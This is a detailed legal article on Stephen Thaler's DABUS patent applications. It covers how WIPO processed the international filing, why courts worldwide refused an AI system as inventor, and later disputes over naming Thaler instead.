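# WIPO, AI inventorship and the DABUS patent applications

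## What DABUS is and how its application passed through WIPO

DABUS is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that Stephen Thaler developed and owns. In 2018 Thaler applied for patents on two products, a food container and a flashing beacon, and in 2019 he named the system as their inventor. Most countries had written their patent laws on the assumption that an inventor is a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal person. One application went through the international filing system of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva. WIPO processed the form and published the application. Most of the patent offices that later ruled on the case refused it, and WIPO's member states have since discussed the wider policy question of AI inventorship.

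A patent gives its owner the exclusive right, for a limited time, to make, use or sell an invention, or to license others to do so. A state grants this right in exchange for public disclosure of how the invention works. WIPO administers treaties but does not grant patents. One of these treaties is the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), under which a single international application can lead to patents in more than 150 countries. In the international phase, WIPO's secretariat, the International Bureau, handles the application centrally, together with a few patent offices that carry out checks and searches. In the national phase that follows, the patent office of each country where the applicant still wants protection decides under its own law whether to grant a patent.

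### Inventor and owner

A patent's inventor is whoever conceived the invention, while its owner is whoever holds the exclusive rights, usually a business. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), the secretariat's survey of the DABUS litigation, describes inventorship as "static" and ownership as "dynamic". A chemist who devises a new compound always remains its inventor, but the patent may pass from the chemist's employer to a firm that buys it, and then to that firm's creditors.

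WIPO cites a dozen national laws under which the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title. This right to apply for and own the patent is called entitlement. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin explained how entitlement works under the UK Patents Act 1977. The inventor is "the actual deviser of the invention". Anyone may apply for a patent, and people who are not inventors, most commonly employers, often do so properly. But the patent can be granted only to the inventor or to someone whose claim derives from the inventor.

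Patent law has not always centred on the inventor. European monarchs of the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries gave out monopolies as favours, and by the early seventeenth century the English Crown had granted them over ordinary goods such as salt and vinegar. Parliament's Statute of Monopolies of 1623 ended the practice, with an exception for the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture. French legislators went further in 1791 and treated an invention as the natural property of whoever conceived it. The US Constitution also tied the exclusive right to inventors, but for the more practical purpose of promoting science and useful arts.

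Thaler's applications depend on separating the inventor, DABUS, from the owner, Thaler. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who leads Thaler's legal team, complained that many critics had missed this distinction. In *The Artificial Inventor Project*, Abbott (2019) wrote that AI systems have neither legal nor moral rights and cannot own property, and that nobody on the team had suggested otherwise. DABUS therefore never held any entitlement that it could pass to Thaler. His UK forms instead based his entitlement on "ownership of the creativity machine DABUS", according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *BL O/741/19* (2019). The team compares this with owning the fruit of one's tree or the calves of one's cow.

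### The system and its two inventions

Sources differ on what DABUS stands for. WIPO expands it as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science", while NIPC Law's *The Return of DABUS* (2025) and EIP's *End of the line*, both by legal practitioners, give the last word as "Sentience".

According to its supporters, DABUS in its simplest form consists of two neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Training sets the first network's connections. The network then alters them further, they say, and this disturbance in effect corrupts what it has learned, producing variations on the things it was trained on. The second network has information about the first one's training data, so it can measure how new each output is. It can also turn the level of disturbance up or down and learn to predict how well an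 output would perform. *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, a University of Surrey press release (Butler, 2019), described the same division of labour between two groups of many networks, with the second group reinforcing ideas according to their predicted novelty and salience.

According to this account, the full-scale system can have thousands of networks, each standing for a concept such as "warmth" or "enjoyment". It joins simple concepts into chains, such as one leading from warm food to enjoyment, and stops when a chain ends in an especially salient concept. Reportedly, nobody told DABUS to invent an emergency light like the beacon. It had a general instruction to look for things that could prevent death, and it combined a way of flashing a light with the need to attract attention.

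This account rests on few sources. WIPO's version comes from a 2022 book chapter by Abbott, and the secretariat qualifies it with "allegedly" and "it is claimed". The UK office (UKIPO) said it accepted DABUS as the creator of both inventions, but this isn't evidence that the machine created them. Its hearing officer, Huw Jones, explained that the office's practice is to take the names of inventors at face value and leave it to others to dispute them.

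The description still matters because it determines whether the inventions are AI-assisted or AI-generated. They are AI-assisted if a person conceived them using AI as a tool, in which case that person is the inventor as usual, and AI-generated if the system conceived them. Abbott accepted that a person could still count as the inventor of an AI system's output if they framed the problem with inventive skill, designed the system for that particular problem, chose the training data skilfully, or picked out the one valuable result among many. He claimed that nobody had done enough here. But Thaler built the system, and someone set it to search for things that could prevent death, so Abbott's claim depends on treating those contributions as too general to amount to invention.

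The container, for drinks among other things, has a wall of roughly even thickness with a fractal profile, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside, and vice versa. According to the abstract in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the account Thaler's team keeps of its own filings, containers of this shape can lock together, are easier to grip, and let heat in and out faster. The beacon, which the team calls a "neural flame", is a light source that flashes about four times a second in an irregular pattern with gaps. The pattern has a fractal dimension (a measure of how densely the pulses fill the time available) of about one half. It is meant to help people, or machines built to spot anomalies, pick the beacon out from competing lights.

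### The filings

Thaler filed applications for the container on 17 October 2018 and for the beacon on 7 November 2018, both at UKIPO and at the European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents under the European Patent Convention and is not an EU body. The European applications designated no inventor, as the EPO's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) records. The British applications did not name one either, and their forms stated only that Thaler was not an inventor. UKIPO did not find this odd, since companies often apply for patents on their employees' inventions, and it gave Thaler the usual sixteen months from filing to name an inventor.

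The Artificial Inventor Project chose the offices deliberately. It explains that UKIPO can examine whether an invention is new, inventive and useful before considering formalities such as the inventor's name. The team says both applications passed that preliminary examination. This made them a clean test case, because an office that then objected to DABUS could hardly say that the products were unpatentable anyway.

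On 23 July 2019 Thaler filed statements in the UK naming DABUS as the inventor, and on 1 August the University of Surrey announced the project to the press. UKIPO replied on 8 August that the law required the inventor to be a person. The EPO had also asked Thaler to name an inventor. He named DABUS and described himself first as its employer and later as its successor in title.

The International Bureau received the international application, which combined the two inventions, on 17 September 2019 under the number PCT/IB2019/057809. Thaler had received the British objection more than five weeks earlier. The date fell within the twelve months that applicants have under Article 4 of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property to file abroad and keep the benefit of a first filing date.

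WIPO reports DABUS filings in 15 jurisdictions besides the UK and the EPO, for a total of 17, while the Artificial Inventor Project lists 18. Taiwan is on the project's list but not in WIPO's survey, which may explain the whole difference. The filings did not all have to go through the PCT, since applicants can also file directly with a national office.

### What the form contained

A PCT application includes a form called the request. In the space for the inventor, the DABUS request had the words "DABUS, The Invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". The request came with a formal declaration of the inventor's identity, a standard sentence in which the applicant declares who invented the subject matter and fills in that inventor's name and address. The DABUS declaration had the same full phrase in place of the name, followed by a street address in St. Charles, Missouri.

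The International Bureau processed the application "normally", according to WIPO. The reason lies in Article 4(1)(v) of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)*, which says the request must name the inventor if at least one designated state (a state where the applicant wants protection) requires the name at the time of filing. If none does, the applicant may put the name in the request or send it later to each office that requires it. Under Rule 4.9 of WIPO's *Regulations under the PCT*, every filing automatically designates all the treaty's member states, so in practice a requirement in any one of them is enough to make the name mandatory.

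Under Article 4(4), omitting the inventor's name has no consequence in a state that requires the name but accepts it after filing. Failing to send the name in a separate notice has no consequence in a state that does not require it.

WIPO reasons that if leaving the inventor's name blank does no harm at this stage, an unusual entry does none either. This argument does not cover every case, since Article 4(4) gives no protection in a state that requires the name at filing. But the receiving office, which receives the international application, has little power to act on such a state's behalf. Under WIPO's *PCT Receiving Office Guidelines*, an office that finds no inventor in the request "may draw" the applicant's attention to the national laws that require one. If the applicant does not answer, the office sends a copy of its letter to the International Bureau. The guidelines do not provide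 for refusal at that point, and the DABUS request did not leave the space blank.

Other rules govern the format of the entry. Under Rule 4.6, the request gives each inventor's name and address. Under Rule 4.4, a natural person's family name comes before the given names, a legal entity appears under its full official designation, and the address must be detailed enough for prompt postal delivery. These rules contain no test for whether a named inventor invented anything. One could still argue that they leave no way to write DABUS's name, because it is neither a natural person nor a legal entity. Rule 4.6 also refers to inventors as "persons".

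The guidelines state that "a legal entity cannot be an inventor". Their first worked example of a defective request is a company with the inventor box ticked, which the receiving office may correct on its own initiative. They give no matching instruction for a machine. An official might have deleted the remark about autonomous generation, because Rule 4.19 requires receiving offices to delete matter that the rules do not provide for, but the name DABUS would have remained.

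Applicants make declarations under Rule 4.17 for the purposes of national law, so that they can meet some countries' requirements early. One of these declarations identifies the inventor. Another, the declaration of inventorship, is for the United States and a few other countries, and the inventor must sign it personally; an attorney cannot sign instead. WIPO mentions only the identity declaration in the DABUS file.

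Rule 4.6(c) is further evidence that the treaty's drafters meant to leave the question of who counts as an inventor to national law. It lets an applicant name different inventors for different countries where national requirements differ, so a disagreement about inventorship can pass unresolved from the international phase into the national phase.

### The inventor in the Paris Convention and TRIPS

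No other treaty would have given the International Bureau a definition of "inventor" to apply. Article 4*ter* of the Paris Convention reads in full, in WIPO's published translation: "The inventor shall have the right to be mentioned as such in the patent." This is a moral right, which entitles the inventor to recognition but not to money. Inventors may waive it unless national law forbids that. Each country decides who the inventor is and how the right works in practice.

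The sentence dates from a 1934 conference in London. A committee on intellectual workers at the International Labour Organization had pressed for inventors to be named in patents, following a 1929 resolution that also called for fair pay for employees who invent. The delegates in London adopted the right to be named without opposition, but could not agree on the employment rules, which they thought too closely tied to contracts between employer and employee. They clearly had people who worked for wages in mind, though they wrote no definition limiting the word "inventor" to such people.

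Article 4*ter* applies well beyond the Paris Convention's own members. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization, has no provision of its own on inventorship. But its Article 2.1 requires members to comply with Articles 1 to 12 and 19 of the Paris Convention, which include Article 4*ter*. States in the PCT are also bound, because only parties to the Paris Convention may join the treaty. So nearly every office that received a DABUS application had to let inventors be named, but no international rule defined what an inventor is.

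The article does little to support Thaler's side either, because a right needs a holder and, in Abbott's own view, DABUS cannot hold rights. Abbott therefore argued for naming the machine for the sake of human inventors. He wrote that an AI system has no interest in credit, but that a person who merely asks one to solve a problem and then signs as the inventor devalues the work of people who actually invent.

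### What publication meant

The International Bureau published the application as WO 2020/079499. Publication is a routine step in the international phase and does not depend on whether any country will grant a patent. The Bureau had not examined whether DABUS conceived the container or the beacon, or whether a machine can legally be an inventor. Even a ruling on those points would not have bound the national offices, because Article 4*bis* of the Paris Convention makes patents for the same invention in different countries independent of one another.

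Thaler's team announced the event carefully. The Artificial Inventor Project's *The first time an AI has been listed as an inventor* claimed only that this was the first published PCT application to name an AI system as the inventor. That can be true even if no one accepted the listing. The team's table of results also lists the PCT application as "published", separately from the patents that national offices have issued. A reader who knows only that WIPO published an application with an AI inventor could easily mistake publication for acceptance.

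The same caution applies to the team's other appearance under WIPO's name, an article by Abbott in favour of AI inventors that WIPO's magazine ran in December 2019. WIPO was also inviting public comments on AI and intellectual property policy at the time. A disclaimer at the foot of the article states that the magazine is not an official document and does not reflect the views of the member states or the secretariat.

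## Why patent offices and courts refused an AI system as inventor

Patent offices and courts gave two main grounds for refusing to accept DABUS as an inventor. One is that "inventor" in their patent law means a human being. The other is that a machine has no legal rights that could pass to its owner, so Thaler was not entitled to a patent. A legislature that allowed machines to be inventors would still need a rule on who owns the resulting patents.

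Neither ground depends on whether DABUS conceived the container and the beacon. The US patent office did not dispute Thaler's account in court, and the parties to the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) agreed that the invention was DABUS's output. The UK Supreme Court noted that nobody had investigated this. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a legal blog post, contrasts the British judges' willingness to take Thaler's statements at face value with the approach of the High Court of Australia.

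### The meaning of "inventor"

The United States has the most explicit definition of an inventor. Thaler filed two US applications in July 2019 that named DABUS as the sole inventor. US law requires inventors to swear or declare that they believe they are the original inventor, and Thaler submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf. The US Patent and Trademark Office refused the applications in April 2020, and a federal district court in Virginia upheld the refusal in 2021.

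Thaler then appealed to the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, and lost on 5 August 2022. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark declined to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems because he thought the wording of the Patent Act was enough to decide the case. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. It does not define "individual", but in 2012 the US Supreme Court had ruled, in a case on another statute, that the word means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. Stark found no such indication in the Patent Act, which refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". He also found nothing in the record to show that an AI system could hold the belief that the inventor's oath requires.

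Thaler also relied on a section of the Act that lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, because "whoever" includes companies elsewhere in the Act. Stark replied that a company's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on who can invent, and that the general word does not override the specific definition of "inventor". Thaler also argued that AI inventorship would encourage innovation, which Stark called speculative. The Federal Circuit left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. The US Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 April 2023.

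British law is less explicit, since the "actual deviser" of an invention is not obviously a human being. UKIPO's hearing officer nevertheless decided on 4 December 2019 that DABUS could not be an inventor. The High Court agreed in September 2020, the Court of Appeal in September 2021 and the UK Supreme Court, unanimously, on 20 December 2023. Lord Kitchin relied on the structure of the Patents Act, citing the entitlement rule in section 7 and the requirement in section 13 that the applicant identify "the person or persons" believed to be the inventor. He concluded that these provisions can only mean that an inventor is a natural person.

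Lord Kitchin also quoted a 2007 House of Lords decision that described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, and the Federal Circuit cited its own rulings that companies and states cannot invent. These precedents are weaker evidence than the statutes, because the judges who wrote them were not considering machines.

The High Court had also reasoned that only human beings can take an "inventive step", the advance over existing knowledge that every patent requires, because only they are capable of mental activity. According to WIPO, the Court of Appeal did not accept this argument. The test for an inventive step is whether the invention would have been obvious to an imaginary skilled person, so it does not depend on the real inventor's mental activity.

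At the EPO, the Receiving Section, which checks the formalities of new applications, heard the container and beacon cases together on 25 November 2019 and sent out its refusals on 27 January 2020. The Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeals on 21 December 2021, in decisions J 8/20 and J 9/20. J 9/20, the EPO's *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021), is almost identical to J 8/20. The Board found that the Receiving Section had acted too early, before Thaler's sixteen months to name an inventor had run out, but it let the refusals stand because Thaler kept the same position on appeal.

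The Board held that an inventor must be "a person with legal capacity", meaning someone who can hold rights and duties. It based this on the ordinary dictionary meaning of "inventor" and on the European Patent Convention, which initially gives the right to a patent to the inventor. Read literally, the Board's wording could include a company, whereas the Receiving Section had required a human being. The difference did not affect DABUS, which is neither a company nor a human being.

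Thaler also argued that the public had a right to know how an invention came about. The EPO Board replied that inventors can choose not to appear in the published patent, which would make little sense if the public had such a right. An applicant who wants to disclose an AI system's role can do so in the description of the invention.

### The Australian judgment for Thaler and its reversal

Australia's Patents Act 1990 does not define "inventor". Under section 15(1), a patent may be granted only to a "person" who is the inventor, is entitled to have the patent assigned to them, derives title from the inventor, or is a dead inventor's legal representative. The patent office decided in February 2021 that Thaler fitted none of these categories. On 30 July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court disagreed. His was the only court judgment in the litigation to hold that DABUS could be an inventor.

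Beach gave three reasons, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. First, "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action, and such nouns can refer to things as well as people, as "dishwasher" does. Second, he thought that many otherwise patentable inventions have no human inventor, and that the law should reflect this. Third, he found nothing in the Act that ruled out a machine. *The importance of human endeavour*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst, adds that he wanted the meaning of "inventor" to evolve so that patents could encourage innovation whether or not it came from human effort.

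Beach avoided the problem of a machine owning property by separating the inventor from the owner. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains that he read the word "person" in the Act as limiting who can receive a patent, not what can invent. In Beach's view, Thaler was a person who derived title to the invention from DABUS.

The Commissioner of Patents appealed, and on 13 April 2022 five judges of the Full Federal Court, instead of the usual three, unanimously reversed the judgment. They held that entitlement to a patent depends on an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons". Allens' *Australia clarifies its position on AI inventorship* (2022) notes that the judges traced the inventor's central role through earlier Australian legislation to the Statute of Monopolies. This history explains why they rejected Beach's separation of inventorship from entitlement. Grammar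 alone could not settle who counts as an inventor, because each way of becoming entitled to a patent leads back to the inventor, who therefore has to be someone from whom rights can come.

Later in 2022, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused Thaler permission to appeal, which made the reversal final. One passage in WIPO's survey mistakenly attributes the reversal of Beach's decision to the High Court.

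Scholars disagreed about Beach's judgment while it stood. WIPO cites Donrich Thaldar and Meshandren Naidoo, who defended it as a forward-looking reading that suited patent law's purposes. Rita Matulionyte replied that people still contribute significantly to what AI systems produce, so Beach had stretched the Act too far. Josef Drexl and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition criticised the judgment for relying on unverified assumptions about what DABUS could do, and for ignoring the consequences of naming an inventor that has no legal capacity.

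The courts that refused DABUS made the same factual assumptions as Beach, but their conclusions depended much less on those assumptions. If a person had in fact conceived the container, DABUS would still not be its inventor, whereas Beach's ruling would have allowed a patent to name the wrong inventor.

### Whether Thaler could own what DABUS produced

Thaler had trouble explaining how he came to own the inventions. He claimed to be DABUS's employer and then its successor in title, but he also told the EPO that machines "do not have legal personality or independent rights". The EPO's President pointed out that if DABUS had no rights, there was nothing for Thaler to succeed to. In the United States, Thaler filed a document that purported to assign DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself.

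The EPO Board agreed that succession requires an existing right that passes from one holder to another. Thaler's fallback request named no inventor and claimed the patent "by virtue of being the owner and creator of DABUS". The Board accepted that the duty to name an inventor arguably disappears when no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still state where the right to the patent came from, and owning the machine does not create that right under the Convention.

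In Britain, Thaler developed the comparison with a cow and its calf into a legal argument based on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. Section 7(2)(b) of the UK Act allows a patent to go to someone who owned the invention from the start under a "rule of law", and Thaler said accession was such a rule. He argued that an invention is property as soon as it is made, since the Act provides for employees' inventions to belong to their employers. He claimed these inventions because he owned DABUS, which he said had produced them, and because he had been the first to possess them.

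Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin rejected this for two reasons. First, an "invention" under section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 is something devised by a person, so without a human inventor there was nothing for Thaler to own under the Act. Lord Kitchin agreed with Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, who had written in the Court of Appeal that patents for machine-made inventions would require an amendment to the Act. Second, accession applies only when tangible property produces new tangible property, and the UK Supreme Court saw "no principled basis" for extending it to ideas for new devices. The calf analogy is also weak because only one farmer can keep a particular calf, but any number of people can know and use the same idea, so owning the source of an idea does not settle who may exclude others from it. Thaler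 made the same argument in Canada, where the patent office also refused him.

One British judge, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal, would have let the applications go ahead. He agreed with his colleagues that DABUS was not an inventor, but he thought Thaler had met his obligations by honestly stating who or what he believed the inventor to be and why he claimed the patent. He did not think it was the patent office's job to decide at that stage whether the claim was sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this position before the UK Supreme Court.

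Lord Kitchin accepted that the office does not investigate plausible statements, but held that it can reject one that is obviously defective. For instance, if company C applies for a patent and relies on a transfer from A to B, the office can reject the claim without gathering evidence, because that transfer gives C no rights. Thaler's claim was similarly defective because, even if everything he said was true, owning DABUS gave him no right to a patent.

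### Patentable inventions that nobody can patent

The refusals did not establish that AI-generated inventions are unpatentable in themselves. Article 52(1) of the European Patent Convention provides patents for inventions that are new, inventive and industrially applicable, and Thaler argued that this is not limited to human-made inventions. The EPO Board agreed, observing that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role in the European patent system". It recognised the odd result that an AI-generated invention could meet every test for a patent while nobody had the right to obtain one.

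Igbokwe (2024), in *Human to machine innovation*, warns that such inventions would become part of the prior art, the existing knowledge against which offices judge new applications. They could then make later inventions, by people or machines, look obvious. The Board left any reform to legislators and noted that it knew of no unrelated application that raised the same problem. Thaler's test cases alone gave it little evidence that the gap was causing harm.

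Japan's courts went further than the EPO. The Tokyo District Court noted in 2024 that the country's basic law on intellectual property gives inventions as an example of what human creative activity produces. In 2025 the Intellectual Property High Court held that patents are available only for inventions with a human inventor. On this reading, an AI-generated invention cannot be patented, regardless of who owns it.

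### The South African patent

In July 2021, South Africa issued a patent that named DABUS as the inventor and included the international application's note that an AI had generated the invention autonomously. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) calls it the world's first patent with an AI inventor. Bloomberg Law's *Inventors Must Be Human, Federal Circuit Rules in Blow to AI* (2022) describes it as Thaler's only remaining win at the time, and WIPO's 2026 survey records no other patent that names DABUS.

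According to WIPO, South Africa granted the DABUS patent without substantive examination, so officials did not assess whether the invention was new or inventive. WIPO cites only an entry in the country's patent journal, with no reasoned decision on whether a machine can be an inventor and no court judgment. The grant therefore shows that an application naming DABUS as inventor could pass through the South African system, but not that South African law recognises AI inventors or that the patent would survive a challenge.

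Thaldar and Naidoo nevertheless praised the South African grant as "progressive and pro-science". Thaler cited it in the United States, but the Federal Circuit gave it no weight because the South African office had not interpreted US law.

### Outcomes in other countries

The table gives the position in ten other jurisdictions, as WIPO recorded it in August 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main decisions | Ground | Status |
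|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Office, October 2021; Tokyo District Court, May 2024; Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025; Supreme Court, March 2026 | The right to a patent arises only if a natural person is the inventor | Refusal final |
| India | Examination report, October 2021; refusal, April 2026 | DABUS lacks legal personality; no proof of Thaler's right to apply; no inventive step | Refused |
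| Israel | Registrar, March 2023; Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court, December 2025 | "Inventor" ordinarily means a human being | Refusal upheld |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents, June 2025 | An inventor must be a natural person | Appeal to the Federal Court filed; no ruling recorded |
| South Korea | Office, September 2022; Seoul Administrative Court, June 2023; Seoul High Court, May 2024 | An inventor must be a natural person; AI has no legal capacity | Application void; office's decision upheld |
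| New Zealand | Office, January 2022; High Court, March 2023 | An inventor must be a natural person, so no entitlement can arise | Refusal upheld |
| China | Office's review panel, January 2024 | An inventor must be a natural person who can hold civil rights | Lawsuit filed; no ruling recorded |
| Brazil | Legal opinion for the office, August 2022 | An applicant cannot designate AI as the inventor | No final decision recorded |
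| Saudi Arabia | Office, January 2024 | An inventor must be a natural person; AI has no legal capacity | Refused |
| Singapore | Formalities check passed, October 2022 | No ruling on inventorship | Abandoned, September 2023 |

The Indian refusal is weaker evidence than the others of how AI inventorship is treated, because the office also found no inventive step and could have refused the patent even if it had accepted DABUS as the inventor. On the same day in April 2026, the office rejected an outside opponent's challenge to the application. The opponent had argued that an inventor must be human. Indian law does not allow that objection in this kind of opposition, although the office could still raise it itself.

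New Zealand's High Court considered whether Parliament had opened the way for machines to be inventors in 2013, when it removed references to "persons" from the relevant provisions. The court found that the purpose of the change was to stop people from claiming to be inventors merely because they had imported an invention.

In South Korea, Thaler argued that his application already met the formal requirements of the PCT. The Seoul Administrative Court replied that the national office could carry out its own checks. It also questioned the factual basis of the case, finding no evidence that any AI could yet act independently of algorithms or data that people provide. The Korean office's commissioner, Lee In-sil, had said earlier that the law might one day have to recognise AI as an inventor, given the pace of AI development (Asia Economy, *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent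 Applications 'Invalid'*).

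## Whether Thaler can be named in place of DABUS

When patent offices objected to DABUS as the inventor, Thaler offered his own name as a fallback but still said that the machine had made the inventions. Courts in Germany and Switzerland accepted him as the inventor on that basis, while a British court and the EPO did not. Much of the difference comes from the wording he added beside his name and from missed deadlines. Only the Swiss court looked at evidence of what he had done.

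The judges who rejected DABUS gave some encouragement to the idea of naming Thaler instead. In 2021 the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal wrote that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from designating himself as inventor. Lord Kitchin said in 2023 that the British case might have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Counsel for UKIPO had told the UK Supreme Court that UKIPO would not have objected to a form naming Thaler.

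### Germany: Thaler's name with a remark about DABUS

Thaler applied for a German patent on the container in October 2019. After the patent office refused to accept DABUS as the inventor, he proposed several alternatives to the Federal Patent Court. In *FOOD CONTAINER* (2021), the court held that a machine has no claim to the "inventor's honour" that naming is meant to recognise. It also refused to let Thaler leave the inventor out. But it accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, because the rules on the form did not prohibit extra information.

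Another panel of the same court was stricter in the beacon case. In June 2023, it ruled that an applicant could not name an AI system as inventor anywhere in an application (Sandys, 2023).

Thaler and the president of the patent office both appealed against the 2021 decision, and both lost on 11 June 2024. The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) requires a human contribution that substantially influenced the overall success, but the contribution does not have to be inventive in itself. The court excludes only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and those made on another person's instructions.

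The judges did not decide whether Thaler met this test. They left open whether it is enough to build, own or possess the system, or whether the inventor must contribute more directly to the result, such as by programming the system for the task, choosing its training data, starting the search or selecting among its outputs. They thought they did not need to settle this because, according to the scientific knowledge of the time, no system looked for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant could always find someone to name.

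That conclusion is open to doubt because every system may depend on some human influence without any one person's influence being substantial. The court also based its view of what AI systems could do on publications from 2019 to 2023, and the argument weakens as systems need less direction.

The Federal Court of Justice treated two wordings differently, even though both could describe the same events. Thaler had also proposed naming himself on the form while adding to the description that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. The court refused this version because a reader could not tell whether DABUS was an aid or the real inventor. It read "caused DABUS to generate" as describing a means that Thaler had used, which is consistent with his name on the form.

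### Switzerland: recognising the result

The Swiss case arose directly from the international application that WIPO had published. Thaler argued that the Swiss patent office had to accept the DABUS entry from the international phase. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument in *Patentanmeldung CH000408/2021 Lebensmittelbehälter* (2025). Under PCT Rule 51*bis*.2, a national office may ask for evidence about the inventor if it has reasonable doubts about the entry, and the court thought the Swiss office had such doubts.

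The Swiss court refused to accept DABUS as the inventor, or an application that named no inventor, but on 26 June 2025 it accepted Thaler as the inventor. Swiss legal writers disagree about who counts as the inventor when an AI system produces the result. Most favour the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. Some favour whoever combines the data and designs the way of collecting it, and others the user who sets the problem. The court found the majority view understandable, since patentability depends on the result and patent law also protects accidental discoveries. It was sceptical of treating the system's owner as the inventor, because paying for research does not make anyone an inventor.

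The court had asked Thaler for evidence after a hearing in October 2024. Both sides agreed that he had helped provide the data and train DABUS, and that he had passed the result to his patent attorneys. Thaler also said that DABUS had found the invention without a user giving it a problem to solve. The patent office said this was technically impossible, but did not identify the human contributions it thought were missing. The judges found Thaler's version questionable but left the point undecided, because the agreed contributions were enough for him to be named as inventor.

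This reasoning is weakest on recognition. Thaler's statement explained that the system turned its chains of concepts into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The court inferred from this that he had recognised a patentable invention himself. Passing on a text is weak evidence of that, and Thaler told the British and European offices that the machine had identified the novelty.

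The court was also less strict about the deadline for naming an inventor than its counterparts elsewhere. It agreed with the patent office that the deadline had passed long before Thaler offered his own name, but still ordered a corrected designation.

In this ruling, the court told the office to resume examination with Thaler as the inventor, but did not grant him a patent. It treated the result as a one-sixth victory because this was only his third choice, and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 Swiss francs in costs. The judgment could be appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's press release *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025).

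### The UK: a form that contradicted itself

On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new British form naming himself as the inventor. The form was for a divisional application, which an applicant splits off from an earlier application and which keeps the earlier filing date if filed in time. An addendum stated that Thaler owned, built, trained and used DABUS, but that DABUS had conceived the invention and he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

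UKIPO refused the application in August 2024, and Thaler appealed. Michael Tappin, a deputy judge of the High Court of Justice, rejected both the divisional filing and the new designation in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025).

Thaler had until 16 June 2021 to name a human inventor in the earlier application, the British national phase of the PCT filing, and did not do so. He filed the divisional on 10 May 2022, two weeks before UKIPO formally ruled on the earlier application, and argued that the earlier one was still pending until that ruling. Tappin held that British law treats such an application as withdrawn as soon as the deadline passes. Otherwise, applicants could gain time simply by asking for a hearing. Without the earlier filing date, the divisional was very likely to fail, because the earlier application had already been published,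 disclosing the invention.

On the designation, Thaler said that his understanding of the law had changed, but not his view of the facts. Tappin pointed out that the UK Supreme Court had not changed the law on when a human being qualifies as an inventor. But he accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed, so he judged the new form only by the documents filed with it. These clearly identified DABUS as the deviser, which made the statement naming Thaler "obviously defective". Tappin compared it with a form on which an applicant claims to be an inventor but explains that an employee devised the invention.

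Thaler's lawyers suggested four grounds for inventorship: training or designing the system, causing it to generate the invention, owning it, or being the first person to appreciate the output. Tappin declined to choose among them and noted that the German and Swiss cases arose under different legislation.

Thaler also complained that he was worse off for being open about DABUS, because an applicant who named themselves as inventor and did not mention the AI would have met no objection. Tappin called this "no doubt correct" and suggested that a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might deserve consideration, though he was not the person to consider it.

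On 21 November 2025 the High Court of Justice refused Thaler permission to appeal. Thaler now argued that whoever devises a computer program is also the inventor of whatever the program devises. Tappin thought this argument had no real prospect of success, but Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

### The EPO: five versions of the designation

Thaler made a similar attempt at the EPO with a divisional application for the container. An examining division refused the application in November 2024, and a technical board dismissed his appeal on 5 February 2026 in decision T 528/25, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). The Board accepted that an applicant can name a human inventor for an invention developed with AI, since using such a system always involves some human input. It declined to decide how much input is enough, but it required a clear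 and consistent statement of who the inventor was.

Thaler's main version used nearly the same addendum as in Britain, and the Board found the same contradiction. In two shorter versions he wrote that he had "caused" DABUS to "conceive of" the invention and that DABUS had identified its novelty. The Board thought these words still described DABUS as the inventor, because recognising what is new is central to an inventor's work. It also doubted that "conceive" was a fair translation of the German *generieren*, "generate".

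Thaler then put the exact German sentence on the EPO's form. The Board refused this too, partly because that form is meant for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one, so the added words left it unclear whether DABUS was also an inventor. The German form also covers applicants who are sole inventors, and on it Thaler had expressly stated that the inventor was the applicant.

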